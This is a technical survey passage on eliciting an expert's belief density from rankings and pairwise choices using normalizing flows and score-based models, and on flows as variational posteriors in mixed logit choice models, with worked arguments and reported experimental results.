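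In the other case, the probability mass diverges into regions where the agent would never expect to find a flat. The probability of a ranking depends only on differences in log-density between candidates in the same set. Suppose a flow fits the rankings well. Dividing its density by 100 throughout the region that contains the candidates, and moving the other 99% of that region's mass far away, leaves those differences and the likelihood unchanged. But almost every sample from the new flow is then a flat unlike any that exists. Mikkola and colleagues note that deep coupling flows are prone to this because they tend to produce enormous sample values. When they used a language model as their expert on Californian housing, the flow fitted by maximum likelihood gave an average of 125 rooms per household, compared with 5.4 in the census data.

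Ordinary flow training discourages mass from diverging because it maximises the log-density of samples from the target, and dividing the density by 100 would lower each sample's log-density by 4.6. A learner that has only rankings has no such samples, but a theorem from research on commuting gives a reason to treat the winners as approximate samples.

### The winner of infinitely many candidates

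Malmberg and Hössjer (2012), in *Argmax over Continuous Indices of Random Variables*, studied people who choose the best of many offers scattered across a map. Each offer's value is a smooth function of its location plus an exponential error. They asked where the best offer lies as the number of offers tends to infinity. In the notation of the flow model, the answer is that the location of the winner has the density

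λ(x) p*(x)^s / ∫ λ(x′) p*(x′)^s dx′,

provided that log p* is bounded and continuous. (Malmberg and Hössjer write s for the average error, so in their formula the utility is divided by s.) If candidates come uniformly from the whole space and s = 1, the winner's density is exactly p*. Asking the agent for the most plausible flat out of all possible flats would then amount to drawing a sample from her belief density.

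The proof uses the theory of extreme values. Let s = 1 and consider all the candidates in some region A. Candidate xᵢ has a total below y + log k with probability 1 − p*(xᵢ)e^(−y)/k. The best total in A stays below that level only if every candidate does, so the probabilities multiply. As k grows, their product approaches

exp(−M(A) e^(−y)),

where M(A) is the integral of λp* over the region. This is a Gumbel distribution shifted upwards by log M(A). The best total outside A follows an independent Gumbel distribution, shifted by the logarithm of the integral over the rest of the space. A contest between two Gumbel variables obeys the Bradley–Terry formula, so the winner lies in A with probability M(A) divided by the integral over the whole space. Since this holds for every region, the winner's density must be proportional to λp*.

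Malmberg and Hössjer (2013), in *Extremal Behaviour, Weak Convergence and Argmax Theory*, gave a simpler proof for offers at random locations. They also tested the result on real commutes. If offers are spread evenly and lose value in proportion to distance, the distance to the best offer should follow a gamma distribution. A fitted gamma curve matched the shorter half of commuting distances in the Stockholm district of Kungsholmen reasonably well.

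Gumbel errors lead to the same limit, because the Plackett–Luce shares average out to it when there are many candidates. The theorem therefore depends on how quickly large errors become rare, but not on the exact form of the errors. Malmberg and Hössjer describe the exponential distribution as an important boundary between lighter and heavier tails.

### The prior and the training objective

Mikkola and colleagues turn this limit into a prior for the flow. A prior over the network's parameters would be hard to choose, since nobody knows which weights correspond to plausible beliefs about flats. They put the prior on the function f instead, through its values at the winning candidates w₁, …, wₙ:

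prior(f) ∝ exp(f(w₁)) × … × exp(f(wₙ)).

Each factor is the flow's density at one winner. With s = 1, the product is the likelihood of these winners if each had beaten infinitely many uniformly drawn rivals. For any other s, the formula would contain the integral of p(x)^s, which changes with the flow's parameters and has no simple form. With s = 1 and a uniform λ, this becomes the integral of the flow's density, which always equals one and drops out.

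The training objective is the logarithm of likelihood times prior:

Σᵢ log P(answer i | f_φ, s) + Σᵢ f_φ(wᵢ).

The sum on the left is the choice term. It is higher when the flow makes the agent's rankings more probable, and it uses both the winners and the losers. The winner term, on the right, is the total log-density at the winners. Ordinary flow training maximises the same quantity for samples from the target, so maximising the winner term amounts to fitting a flow to the winner density by maximum likelihood.

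Each term makes up for a weakness of the other. The winner term penalises sending mass far away, because that lowers the density at every winner. It also makes narrow spikes less attractive, because the flow has to share its mass among all the winners. In a two-dimensional illustration, Mikkola and colleagues recovered the right shape from ten rankings of five candidates. The choice term corrects the winner density by taking into account which candidates the winners beat, information that the winners alone do not contain.

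A training step takes a small batch of rankings, runs the flow backwards at every candidate to find its log-density, computes both terms of the objective, and updates the parameters to increase the objective. This takes about as much computation as training an ordinary flow on the same number of points.

The winner term is a prior only in a loose sense. A Bayesian prior describes what the learner believed before seeing the data, but the winner term is built from the data, and each winner counts twice, once in the choice term and once in the winner term. Mikkola and colleagues call it an "empirical functional prior" and defend it as a way to regularise the solution, which is what it does in practice.

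### Why small choice sets widen the estimate

An agent can compare only finitely many flats, and the winners of small contests are more spread out than samples from her belief density. Suppose her belief density is four times as high over one half of the feature space as over the other, so that she gives the favoured half a probability of 80%. Candidates are drawn uniformly from the whole space, and s = 1. With two candidates, both come from the favoured half 25% of the time, in which case the winner must too. The candidates come from different halves 50% of the time, and the one from the favoured half wins 87.5% of those contests. In total, 69% of winners lie in the favoured half. This share rises to 76% with three candidates and 79% with five.

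Convergence is much slower when the belief is concentrated. If the agent places 80% of her probability in just 1% of the feature space, a set of five random candidates includes at least one from that region only 4.9% of the time, so at most 4.9% of the winners can come from it. Such concentration becomes more common as the number of features grows, because a region that covers much of each feature's range can be a tiny fraction of the whole space.

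Mikkola and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a standard normal belief density and candidates drawn uniformly between −5 and 5. The winner density almost matches the belief density with ten candidates per question, but with two it is close to the belief density raised to the power 1/5, which makes a normal curve's standard deviation about 2.2 times as large. They found this single exponent empirically as an approximation, and their 2025 paper replaces it with an exact relation that varies from point to point.

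The choice term reduces the bias but cannot remove it. In the example with two halves, given unlimited pairs, the choice term alone would lead to the correct 80% and the winner term alone to 69%. Their sum is greatest at about 73%, a density ratio of 2.7 instead of 4. This prior gains another factor with every answer, so its influence relative to the choice term never declines, as an ordinary prior's would. Mikkola and colleagues observed that accuracy sometimes worsened slightly with very many rankings, which they attribute to the mismatch between the finite k of the questions and the infinite k of the prior.

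A noisier expert widens the estimate further. If the true rate is 0.5 but the learner uses 1, a flat with four times the density of its rival wins only 75% of the time, and the choice term fits a density ratio of 2. The winners are also more scattered, so both terms widen the estimate.

The sampling density can also make the winner density narrower. If the candidates are drawn from the agent's belief density p*(x) and s = 1, the winner density is proportional to p*(x)² in the limit of many candidates. If p* is normal, the winners' standard deviation is then about 30% too small. Concentrating the questions on plausible flats therefore offsets some of the widening, but the amount depends on the agent's belief, which is not yet known.

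### What the log-density form requires

A flow gives a density over real numbers, so it suits continuous features such as rent and travel time. The learner must first convert a yes-or-no feature such as a balcony, or the text of a chatbot's answer, into continuous features.

The choice of units also matters when the density represents a belief. Suppose the agent thinks the logarithm of some quantity follows a standard normal distribution. On the logarithmic scale, her density is highest at 0, which corresponds to a quantity of 1. On the original scale, the change of variables moves the peak to 0.37. Whether she ranks 1 or 0.37 as more probable therefore depends on the scale. Her preference between two flats, however, need not depend on the units used to describe them. Mikkola and colleagues show that the choice model keeps its form under new coordinates if each option keeps its old utility.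 But the exponential of that utility, once normalised, is generally a different distribution from the original one rewritten in the new coordinates.

A density must integrate to one, so the exponential of the utility, exp(f), must have a finite integral. If the space of options is unbounded, this rules out a utility that is constant everywhere or one that keeps rising with salary. Mikkola and colleagues avoid this in their theory by assuming that the options lie in a bounded region, where exp(f) has a finite integral for any bounded, continuous f. Unless its last layer restricts its output to that region, a flow with a normal base still has tails, so its utility falls at the extremes even for a feature that people always want more of.

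Mikkola and colleagues treat the noise scale as known, setting s = 1 in the choice term of all their experiments, including those in which the expert did not follow the assumed model. They acknowledge that the method is efficient only for exponential noise with this value, and that practical use would require an explicit estimate of the noise. Without one, the learner may still rank the options and locate the peaks correctly, but the width of the density depends partly on the assumed value of s.

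Training returns a single density, the one with the highest posterior value the optimiser found. The spread of the flow's samples represents the agent's uncertainty about flats, not the learner's epistemic uncertainty about the agent's beliefs, so a flow trained on ten rankings looks as definite as one trained on ten thousand. To put error bars on the density, the learner would have to refit the flow to resampled rankings or infer a distribution over densities.

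## What flows learned from comparisons have achieved

Researchers can check an estimated belief density only if they know the true one, so Mikkola and colleagues began their 2024 experiments with simulated experts. They chose a target density, drew candidates, and generated answers from the choice model that the flow assumes, with exponential errors and s = 1. The expert ranked five candidates in each question and answered 100 questions per feature, so a target with two features took 200 rankings and one with twenty took 2,000.

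Two-thirds of the candidates came from a uniform distribution and a third from a normal distribution centred on the target's mean. This made the task easier than real elicitation, because a statistician would not know that mean in advance.

For comparison, they fitted a factorised normal distribution, which treats the features as independent, to the same rankings with the same objective. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the estimate and the target, and also a marginal error, which compares the estimated and true distributions of each feature separately and averages the results. The marginal error ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

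| Target | Shape | Wasserstein distance, normal → flow | Marginal error, normal → flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onemoon2D | Crescent | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.30 → 0.21 |
| Gaussian6D | Correlated normal | 1.74 → 1.29 | 0.20 → 0.09 |
| Twogaussians10D | Two crossed ridges | 7.31 → 2.60 | 0.47 → 0.08 |
| Twogaussians20D | Two crossed ridges | 11.07 → 4.55 | 0.47 → 0.08 |
| Funnel10D | Funnel | 5.13 → 3.92 | 0.27 → 0.18 |
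| Abalone7D | Measurements of sea snails | 0.53 → 0.34 | 0.26 → 0.29 |

Wasserstein distances depend on the scale and number of the features, so they are comparable within a row but not between rows.

### Correlation or shape

The flow had a smaller Wasserstein distance to every target than the baseline did, including Gaussian6D, which is a normal distribution. Each pair of features in Gaussian6D has a correlation of 0.67, but the baseline fixes all correlations at zero. A normal distribution with a full covariance matrix could match this target exactly with 27 parameters, so the Gaussian6D result is not evidence that a flow's extra flexibility helps.

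A model that cannot represent correlations can get even the marginals wrong. In Twogaussians10D, each feature on its own follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, which the baseline could represent exactly, yet its marginal error was 0.47. A normal distribution with the right mean and a standard deviation of 2.9 would roughly match both that error and the reported Wasserstein distance, so the baseline was probably almost three times too wide. The likely reason is that the expert's belief lies along narrow ridges, and a candidate slightly off a ridge loses almost every comparison. A model without correlations cannot predict which candidates those are, and a flatter density reduces the penalty for its wrong predictions.

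Despite its name, Twogaussians10D has only one peak, because its two ridges cross at a shared centre. Its features are strongly correlated within two groups of five. A full covariance matrix would capture these correlations, but not the cross shape. Mikkola and colleagues did not test such a baseline, so their results do not show how much of the fall from 7.31 to 2.60 a much simpler model could have achieved.

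Onemoon2D and Funnel10D are cleaner tests because a covariance matrix would add nothing. The crescent is symmetrical about its axis, and in the funnel the first feature sets the spread of the other nine without shifting their averages, so all correlations are zero in both targets. The flow still reduced the Wasserstein distance by 44% on the crescent and 24% on the funnel, although it had trouble with the funnel's narrow end. These improvements must come from representing a shape that no normal distribution has.

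Abalone7D uses data on 4,177 sea snails. Mikkola and colleagues fitted one flow to the seven continuous measurements, treated it as the expert's belief density, and trained a second flow on comparisons between the real snails. This setup favours the method because the target is itself a flow. The second flow captured the correlations almost perfectly but had a slightly higher marginal error than the baseline. This may be because the candidates came from nearly the same distribution as the target, which makes the winner density narrower than the belief density.

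In a variation closer to ordinary preference learning, the expert always chose the older snail. The flow fitted these choices better than the baseline did, with a log-likelihood of −3.52 against −5.25, even though the expert made no errors and the model assumed s = 1.

### Larger sets and more questions

The flow is much more accurate when the expert ranks more candidates at once. With 100 questions on Onemoon2D, the Wasserstein distance was 0.70 for pairs, 0.39 for sets of three, 0.17 for sets of five and 0.11 for sets of ten. With 500 questions on Twogaussians10D, it fell from 5.47 for pairs to 2.20 for sets of ten.

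Larger sets help partly because their winners are closer to samples from the belief density, and partly because each answer contains more information. A ranking of ten items gives the order of 45 pairs, so 100 such rankings give the order of 4,500 pairs, while 100 pairwise questions give the order of only 100. The experiments fix the number of questions, so they cannot separate these two effects.

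Collecting more rankings helped much less. On Twogaussians10D with sets of five, the distance was 2.57 after 500 rankings and 2.66 after 10,000. On Onemoon2D it rose from 0.17 after 100 rankings to 0.23 after 1,000. By then the learned density had almost exactly the right shape but was too wide, as one would expect because the winner term does not fade as data accumulate. With only 25 rankings, the average distance on Onemoon2D was 0.67 with a standard deviation of 1.34, so some runs presumably failed badly.

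The choice of candidates also affected how well the flow did. Once more than half of them came from the normal distribution around the target's mean, the flow did about as well as with candidates drawn from the target itself.

### An exact link between winners and beliefs

In 2025, Mikkola and colleagues replaced their approximate relation between the winner density and the belief density with an exact one, and replaced the flow with a score-based model. The score is the gradient of the log-density. At each point it gives the direction in which the log-density rises fastest and how steeply it rises. If p is the belief density and p_w is the density of winners in pairwise comparisons between uniformly drawn candidates, then

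∇log p(x) = τ(x) ∇log p_w(x).

The factor τ(x) is a positive number that varies from point to point. Mikkola and colleagues call it the tempering field, and they derive it for both Bradley–Terry and exponential errors.

The relation holds because a candidate's chance of beating a random rival depends only on its own utility. Two flats with the same belief density therefore have the same winner density. The two densities share their contour lines, so their gradients point the same way and differ only in length. Let h(u) be the average chance that a candidate with utility u beats a random rival. The winner density is proportional to h(log p(x)), and the chain rule gives τ = h/h′. Under the Bradley–Terry model with noise scale s, this becomes

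τ(x) = s × (average of P) / (average of P(1 − P)),

where P is the probability that x beats a particular rival and the averages run over all possible rivals.

If s = 1 and every rival has the same density, the formula reduces to τ = 1/(1 − P). A flat that wins 10% of its comparisons then has τ ≈ 1.1, one that wins half has τ = 2, and one that wins 90% has τ = 10. Near a peak of the belief density, a flat already beats almost every rival, so making it more plausible hardly raises its winning rate. The winner density is therefore not steep enough near the peak, and multiplying by τ corrects this.

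The 2024 paper's approximation raises the belief density to a single power, which amounts to using the same τ everywhere. For a standard normal belief density with candidates between −5 and 5 and Bradley–Terry noise with s = 1, the exact formula gives τ of about 8.9 at the centre, 5.8 at x = 3 and 1.4 at x = 5. A constant τ of 5 would make the centre too flat and the edges too steep.

Mikkola and colleagues also derive the cost of this simplification. If τ is constant, the average squared error in the score is

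E[(τ − τ(X))² ‖∇log p_w(X)‖²],

where X is a draw from the belief density. A wrong factor does no harm where the winner density is level and the most harm where it is steep. The best constant is accordingly a weighted average of τ(x), with more weight on the steep places.

The learner does not know τ(x), because the formula contains the belief density itself. The method therefore has three steps:

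1. A diffusion model, a neural network that learns scores by removing noise from data, learns the score of the winner density. It trains on winners and losers together, with the loser hidden half the time, because the losers show where winners are rare.
2. A second network estimates the utility from the same answers by maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The learner puts its utility differences into the formula for τ(x), using weighted samples from the diffusion model to represent all possible rivals.
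3. The learner multiplies the winner score by τ(x) and generates samples from the belief density. It starts with random points and repeatedly moves each one a small step along the scaled score, plus a random disturbance, while lowering the noise level.

The second network is an ordinary nonlinear utility model. It is hard to fit well because comparisons determine the overall scale and the tails of its utility poorly, so too much or too little regularisation makes τ(x) too small or too large. The sampler adds another error because it also applies the relation to densities blurred with noise, and the relation is exact only for the original densities. Mikkola and colleagues leave the size of this error to future work. The method also requires knowing the density from which the candidates were drawn. If that density is not uniform, a change of coordinates makes it uniform.

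### The flow against the score-based method

Mikkola and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated experts who answered only pairwise questions, with 1,000 questions for each feature. They ran the score-based method once with the best constant τ and once with the full τ(x).

| Target | Wasserstein: flow | Wasserstein: constant τ | Wasserstein: τ(x) | Marginal error: flow | Marginal error: τ(x) |
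|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onemoon2D | 1.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Twomoons2D | 1.29 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Ring2D | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian4D | 6.12 | 1.69 | 1.40 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Mixturegaussians4D | 3.75 | 1.23 | 1.09 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Stargaussian6D | 2.25 | 1.55 | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Mixturegaussians10D | 1.41 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian16D | 5.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

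The score-based method had the lower Wasserstein distance on every target, but little of the improvement came from varying the factor τ. On Onemoon2D, a constant τ gave 93% of the improvement.

The largest gap was on Gaussian4D, a normal distribution that any flow can represent, so the gap cannot be mainly due to limits on the shapes a flow can represent. A more plausible explanation is that the flow's density is too wide. For targets with up to four features, the candidates came from a uniform distribution, and the winners of uniformly drawn pairs are far more spread out than the belief density. For the larger targets, the candidates came from normal distributions (a mixture of them for Mixturegaussians10D) around the target's mean with three times its variance. This offsets some of the widening, and the gap shrank to 5.50 against 5.00 on Gaussian16D.

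On Ring2D, the flow put too many samples in the empty centre. A flow with a normal base cannot leave a hole completely empty, but Mikkola and colleagues point to another cause, the moderately high winner density in the centre. The score-based method can correct for this with τ(x). Mixturegaussians4D, a mixture of four separate normal distributions, tests the flow on a target with several peaks, whereas the targets in the 2024 experiments mostly had one. The flow's Wasserstein distance there was more than three times that of the score-based method.

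The flow had the lower marginal error in one case, Mixturegaussians10D, with 0.19 against 0.26. A constant τ also did better there than the full τ(x), with a marginal error of 0.14. Mikkola and colleagues attribute such failures to overestimates of the tempering field, which make some marginals too narrow. The exact relation helps only when the learner can estimate τ(x) accurately, which evidently becomes harder with ten features.

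### Did the flow get the right noise model?

The simulated expert followed the Bradley–Terry model with errors of variance 1, and the score-based method assumed the same model and variance. For the flow, Mikkola and colleagues used the published code with the configuration files of the most similar 2024 experiment. The 2024 paper used exponential errors with s = 1 in its likelihood throughout, and the 2025 appendix mentions no change. The flow therefore almost certainly assumed the wrong family of errors but the right variance, since exponential errors with s = 1 also have variance 1.

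This mismatch probably accounts for little of the gap, because the two error families give similar choice probabilities at equal variance. Mikkola and colleagues also tested the score-based method on experts whose errors differed from those it assumed. When the expert made exponential errors with s = 1, the distance on Onemoon2D was 0.25, lower than the 0.37 for an expert who matched the assumptions. Bradley–Terry noise 6.4 times as large as assumed raised the distance only to 0.60. They report no equivalent test for the flow, so the exact effect on the comparison is unknown.

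The questions themselves were probably a bigger problem. The borrowed configuration files came from experiments with rankings of five, and according to the 2024 paper, small sets combined with many questions make the estimate too wide. In that paper, 100 pairs on Onemoon2D gave a distance of 0.70, about half the 1.37 that the flow reached with 2,000 pairs in 2025. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier test took a third of its candidates from around the target's mean and used an expert with the assumed exponential errors. Still, if the problem had been too little data, twenty times as many answers should have helped. The 2025 results are good evidence against using the flow on uniformly drawn pairs, but they do not show which method is better for rankings of five.

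### A language model as the expert

Neither paper tested people. In 2024, Mikkola and colleagues instead used Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, because it could answer any number of questions and was unlikely to follow their choice model exactly. They collected 220 rankings from it, each ordering five descriptions of Californian neighbourhoods from most to least likely. Each description gave eight features, such as median income, the age of the houses and rooms per household. In 2025, Mikkola and colleagues converted the same rankings into pairs and fitted both methods to 220 of the pairs.

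| Average | Census data | Flow, 220 rankings | Flow, 220 pairs | Score-based, 220 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms per household | 5.43 | 6.28 | 6.68 | 6.66 |
| Bedrooms per household | 1.10 | 1.58 | 1.49 | 1.53 |
| People per household | 3.07 | 3.37 | 3.36 | 4.70 |
| Population of the area | 1,425 | 2,868 | 2,948 | 2,998 |
| Age of houses (years) | 28.6 | 27.2 | 28.5 | 27.6 |

(The 2024 paper's own table has the labels of the fits with and without the winner term reversed, as its caption and text make clear.)

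Both papers report a clear resemblance between the elicited distributions and the census data. This is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because the aim was to recover Claude's belief, which is unknown. If Claude was wrong about Californian housing, an accurate method would match the census poorly, while a method whose errors happened to cancel Claude's could match it well.

The prompt also complicates the test because it named the dataset and gave the average population of an area as 1,425.5. Claude could have taken a correct estimate of that average from the prompt, but all three estimates are about twice as high.

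The range of values in the questions may partly explain both the resemblance and the errors. Mikkola and colleagues drew each feature uniformly between its 1st and 99th percentiles in the census data, so the candidates stayed within realistic limits whatever Claude answered. A model that learned nothing from the answers would have averages near the midpoints of those ranges. For a skewed feature such as population, with many small areas and a few very large ones, the midpoint is well above the true average. Neither paper compares the estimates with these midpoints. The flow's averages also changed little between rankings and pairs, although 220 rankings of five contain ten times as many pairwise comparisons.

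The flow's averages were far less realistic without the winner term, which is some evidence that the term helps. The experiment provides little evidence that the score-based method is better than the flow. The flow's averages were closer to the census for five of the eight features, and the score-based estimate of people per household had an implausibly long tail.

### Speed, density and the expert's time

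A flow generates a sample in one pass through the network and gives its exact density. The score-based method took about 0.03 seconds per sample with two features and 1.2 seconds with sixteen. Drawing 40,000 samples for Gaussian16D took 13 hours, and training and estimating τ(x) took more than an additional hour and a half. Mikkola and colleagues had not optimised the sampling for speed.

Finding the density at a point is also harder with the score-based method, which has to solve a differential equation for each point. Mikkola and colleagues regard it as an open question whether diffusion models give reliable densities at individual points. This is a serious drawback if the belief is to serve as a prior, because a Bayesian analysis may need its density at many thousands of parameter values. A statistician could instead train an ordinary flow on samples from the score-based method. This would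 combine the more accurate estimate with a fast density, but add another approximation.

The number of questions may be the greater obstacle with human experts. At ten seconds per pair, 1,000 pairs per feature would take five and a half hours for two features and 44 hours for sixteen. Mikkola and colleagues fit a two-dimensional target well with 200 pairs, but they warn that the method may need careful tuning below about 100 pairs per feature. They suggest choosing each question based on earlier answers, so that more candidates fall where the expert's density is high, but they have not tested this.

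Using existing collections of human comparisons would save the expert's time, but the learner would first have to estimate how their candidates were chosen. How the pairs were formed can also change what a fitted utility means. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that if the preferred and rejected options are conditionally independent, the Bradley–Terry model recovers the log of the ratio of their densities. This would apply, for example, if someone collected good and bad answers separately and paired them at random. In expert elicitation, the expert chooses within a given pair, so the winner and the loser are not independent. The same model then recovers her log belief density, up to a constant, provided that her errors follow the Bradley–Terry model at the assumed scale. Anyone who fits a density to an existing dataset therefore needs to know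 how its pairs were formed before treating the result as someone's belief.

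## Flows as posteriors over the parameters of a choice model

A flow used as the utility function gives a single estimate without error bars. The alternative is to keep a utility of a specified form, such as a weighted sum, and use the flow to represent the learner's uncertainty about the weights.

Suppose the flat-hunter loses utility a for every hundred of rent and b for every minute of travel. Bayes' rule combines what the learner believed about a and b beforehand with her choices y:

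p(a, b | y) = p(y | a, b) p(a, b) / p(y).

Here p(a, b) is the prior, and p(y | a, b) is the likelihood, the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities of her choices. The denominator p(y) is the average of the likelihood over all values of a and b, weighted by the prior. This average is an integral with no formula because the usual priors are not conjugate to the Bradley–Terry likelihood, as Wang, Liu and colleagues explain in *Preference Construction* (2025). Multiplying the two does not give a distribution in the prior's family. For two weights, a computer can add up the values on a grid of 100 × 100 points, but for ten weights, a grid with 100 points per weight would have 10²⁰ points.

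Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the integral by moving through the parameter values so that it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Variational inference instead searches a family of manageable distributions for the member closest to the posterior. *Bayesian Machine Learning Methods For Large Scale Demand Estimation* (Schmidt, 2026) compared the two on simulated choices and supermarket data. MCMC gave the most accurate predictions but needed too much computation for the large supermarket dataset, while variational inference was much faster and only slightly less accurate.

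### Tastes and uncertainty in the mixed logit model

The mixed logit model gives every person her own weights. Person n has a vector of weights βₙ and chooses option j, with features xⱼ, with probability

P(j | βₙ) = exp(βₙ · xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(βₙ · xₖ), where βₙ ~ N(ζ, Ω).

The vector ζ holds the average weights in the population, and the matrix Ω describes how the weights vary and correlate across people. To predict a new person's choice, the model averages the choice probability over the distribution of weights, as described in *logitr* (2022), a paper on software for fitting such models.

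A Bayesian mixed logit therefore contains several distributions that are easy to confuse:

| Distribution | What it describes | Effect of surveying more people |
|---|---|---|
| Taste distribution N(ζ, Ω) | Differences between people | Its true width stays the same |
| Posterior of ζ and Ω | Uncertainty about the population | It narrows |
| Posterior of βₙ | Uncertainty about one person | It narrows little without more answers from her |

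Suppose the weight on travel time has a standard deviation of 0.05 across people. Even if the learner knew the exact weight of everyone in the sample, the posterior over the population's average weight would have a standard deviation of about 0.0022 with 500 people and 0.00022 with 50,000. The taste distribution would still have a standard deviation of 0.05.

The model assumes that tastes are normally distributed. McFadden and Train proved in 2000 that a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model, but *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) points out that the theorem does not help researchers find the right taste distribution. In simulations from *Scalable Nonparametric Demand Estimation in Differentiated Product Markets* (2026), where price sensitivity followed a lognormal distribution, a model that assumed normal tastes underestimated how many customers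 would switch to another product and overestimated how many would buy nothing. A more flexible posterior for ζ and Ω cannot correct these errors, because it only describes uncertainty about the parameters of the wrong distribution.

### The evidence lower bound

Write θ for all the unknown parameters and q(θ) for the approximation. Variational inference rests on the identity

log p(y) = E_q[log p(y, θ) − log q(θ)] + KL(q ‖ p(θ | y)).

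The first term on the right is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the approximation to the posterior, which is never negative. Since the left-hand side does not depend on q, raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. The ELBO contains only the likelihood, the prior and q, so the learner can raise it without computing p(y).

If q is a flow, the learner draws noise z from the base distribution and sets θ = T(z). The change-of-variables formula then turns the ELBO into

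E_z[log p(y, T(z)) − log p(z) + log |det J(z)|].

At each training step, the learner draws noise, passes it through the flow, evaluates the prior and likelihood at the resulting parameters, and adjusts the flow to increase the average.

The log-determinant stops the flow's distribution from shrinking to a point. If the map is T(z) = m + sz and the posterior is a standard normal distribution, the ELBO is, up to a constant, −(m² + s²)/2 + log s, which is greatest at the correct values m = 0 and s = 1. Without log s, which is the log-determinant here, the maximum would be at s = 0, and the approximation would collapse onto the most probable parameter value with no uncertainty.

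### What the Sylvester flow replaced

*Scaling Bayesian inference of mixed multinomial logit models to very large datasets* (Rodrigues, 2020) used variational inference to fit mixed logit models to simulated choices. Each choice had five options, and the models had five weights that varied between people and three that everyone shared. The study was mostly about speed. A neural network took a person's choices as input and returned a normal approximation to the posterior of that person's weights, so the number of parameters to fit did not grow with the number of people.

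With 5,000 people and ten choices each, maximum simulated likelihood took 150 minutes, Gibbs sampling (a form of MCMC) took 82, and the variational methods took two to three. With 50,000 people, the variational versions with the neural network finished in under 11 minutes. The variational methods lost accuracy mainly in estimating how people differ. At 5,000 people, the error in Ω was 0.079 for the best variational version and 0.047 for Gibbs sampling, although Rodrigues describes the accuracy as uncompromised.

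A separate experiment tested the flow without the neural network. Rodrigues drew the average weights ζ from a lognormal distribution and compared three forms for q(ζ), the approximate posterior of those averages: a normal distribution, a lognormal distribution and a Sylvester flow. The flow replaced only q(ζ). Tastes still followed a normal distribution across people, and the posterior of each person's weights kept its simple form.

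| People × choices each | Log-likelihood: lognormal | Log-likelihood: normal | Log-likelihood: flow | Run time, normal → flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 5 | −3,034 | −3,025 | −3,020 | 222 → 272 s |
| 500 × 10 | −6,239 | −6,238 | −6,227 | 222 → 268 s |
| 2,000 × 5 | −12,319 | −12,283 | −12,261 | 232 → 279 s |
| 2,000 × 10 | −25,150 | −25,144 | −25,093 | 232 → 278 s |

(These are simulated log-likelihoods, which average over random draws of tastes.)

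The flow fitted best every time and took about 20% longer. Its advantage over the normal approximation was small, at 0.002 to 0.003 per choice, which raises the probability of a typical observed choice by about 0.25%. The standard deviations between runs, from about 45 to 148, were larger than any of the differences. If all three methods were fitted to the same simulated datasets, much of that variation would cancel out, but Rodrigues does not report the paired differences.

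The flow also probably did not do better by capturing an unusual shape. Rodrigues's factorised approximation treats ζ, Ω and each person's weights as independent in the posterior. Under that assumption, the best q(ζ) is the lognormal prior multiplied by a normal curve, which becomes narrower as the number of people grows. With 500 people, the curve is so narrow that the prior hardly changes its shape, so the best q(ζ) is almost normal unless an average weight is very close to zero. The flow may have done better because it represented correlations between the five averages, or because it was easier to optimise. Rodrigues does not state whether the normal approximation included those correlations.

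A higher log-likelihood also does not show that the uncertainty is right. The experiment did not compare the flow's posterior with one from MCMC or check whether the flow's intervals contained the true averages.

### Dependence between the person and the population

The factorised form can make the posterior too narrow whatever shape q(ζ) has. Suppose a single weight varies between people with a known standard deviation σ, and each person's choices reveal her own weight with a normal error that also has standard deviation σ. With N people and a flat prior, the exact posterior of the average has standard deviation σ√(2/N). The best factorised approximation has σ/√N, which is 29% too small, because it ignores that a higher population average would raise the learner's estimate of every individual's weight. Replacing q(ζ) with a flow would not fix this, because the best factorised approximation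 is already normal.

*Going With the Flow* (2025), a paper on regression, contrasts flows, which naturally capture dependence between parameters, with factorised approximations. But a flow captures dependence only among the parameters it covers. A flow over ζ, Ω and every person's weights would capture the dependence that Rodrigues's version missed, but it would have thousands of dimensions.

Since 2025, research on mixed logit has addressed the problem mainly by improving normal approximations. In *Variational inference for hierarchical models with conditional scale and skewness corrections*, Kock, Tan and colleagues (2025) let the centre and spread of each person's approximate posterior depend on the population parameters. They then correct for skewness by reflecting some samples to the other side of the centre. If the posterior density one unit above the centre is three times the density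 one unit below, a sample from below moves up with probability 3/4 and a sample from above moves down with probability 1/4. The correction adds no parameters to fit, and they report that the method is substantially more accurate than standard normal approximations, with a modest increase in computation.

Zhang, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2026), in *Conjugating Variational Inference for Large Mixed Multinomial Logit Models and Consumer Choice*, also make the approximation for individual coefficients depend on the population parameters. They use a normal distribution, which they obtain from a quadratic approximation to the log-likelihood. They applied the method to more than half a million pasta purchases from 381 stores, with 56 to 76 varying coefficients. They report that it performs competitively with Rodrigues's neural-network method in simulations of up to five million observations.

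Other recent choice models also don't use flows. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) draws posterior samples for a neural-network utility by adding noise to gradient steps. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), which models how travellers learn from experience, uses the fully factorised form and acknowledges that the choice of family may affect the posterior.

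### How a flexible posterior can miss a peak

A flow has a clearer advantage when the posterior has several peaks. Suppose the flat-hunter wants to live near her mother, and the learner has to infer where the mother lives. The utility of a flat falls with its straight-line distance from the mother's home. If every flat in the comparisons lies along a straight east–west railway, a house 5 km north of the line is as far from each flat as the house directly opposite, 5 km south of the line. The learner can't tell from her choices which house is the mother's, so if the prior is symmetrical about the railway, the posterior has two equal peaks.

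Suppose each peak is normal with a standard deviation of 1 km. Maximising the ELBO minimises KL(q ‖ p), the average of log q − log p over samples from the approximation q. Researchers call this the reverse divergence because maximum-likelihood training minimises KL(p ‖ q), which averages over samples from the target p.

| Approximation | Reverse, KL(q ‖ p) | Forward, KL(p ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve on the northern peak only | 0.69 | 24.3 |
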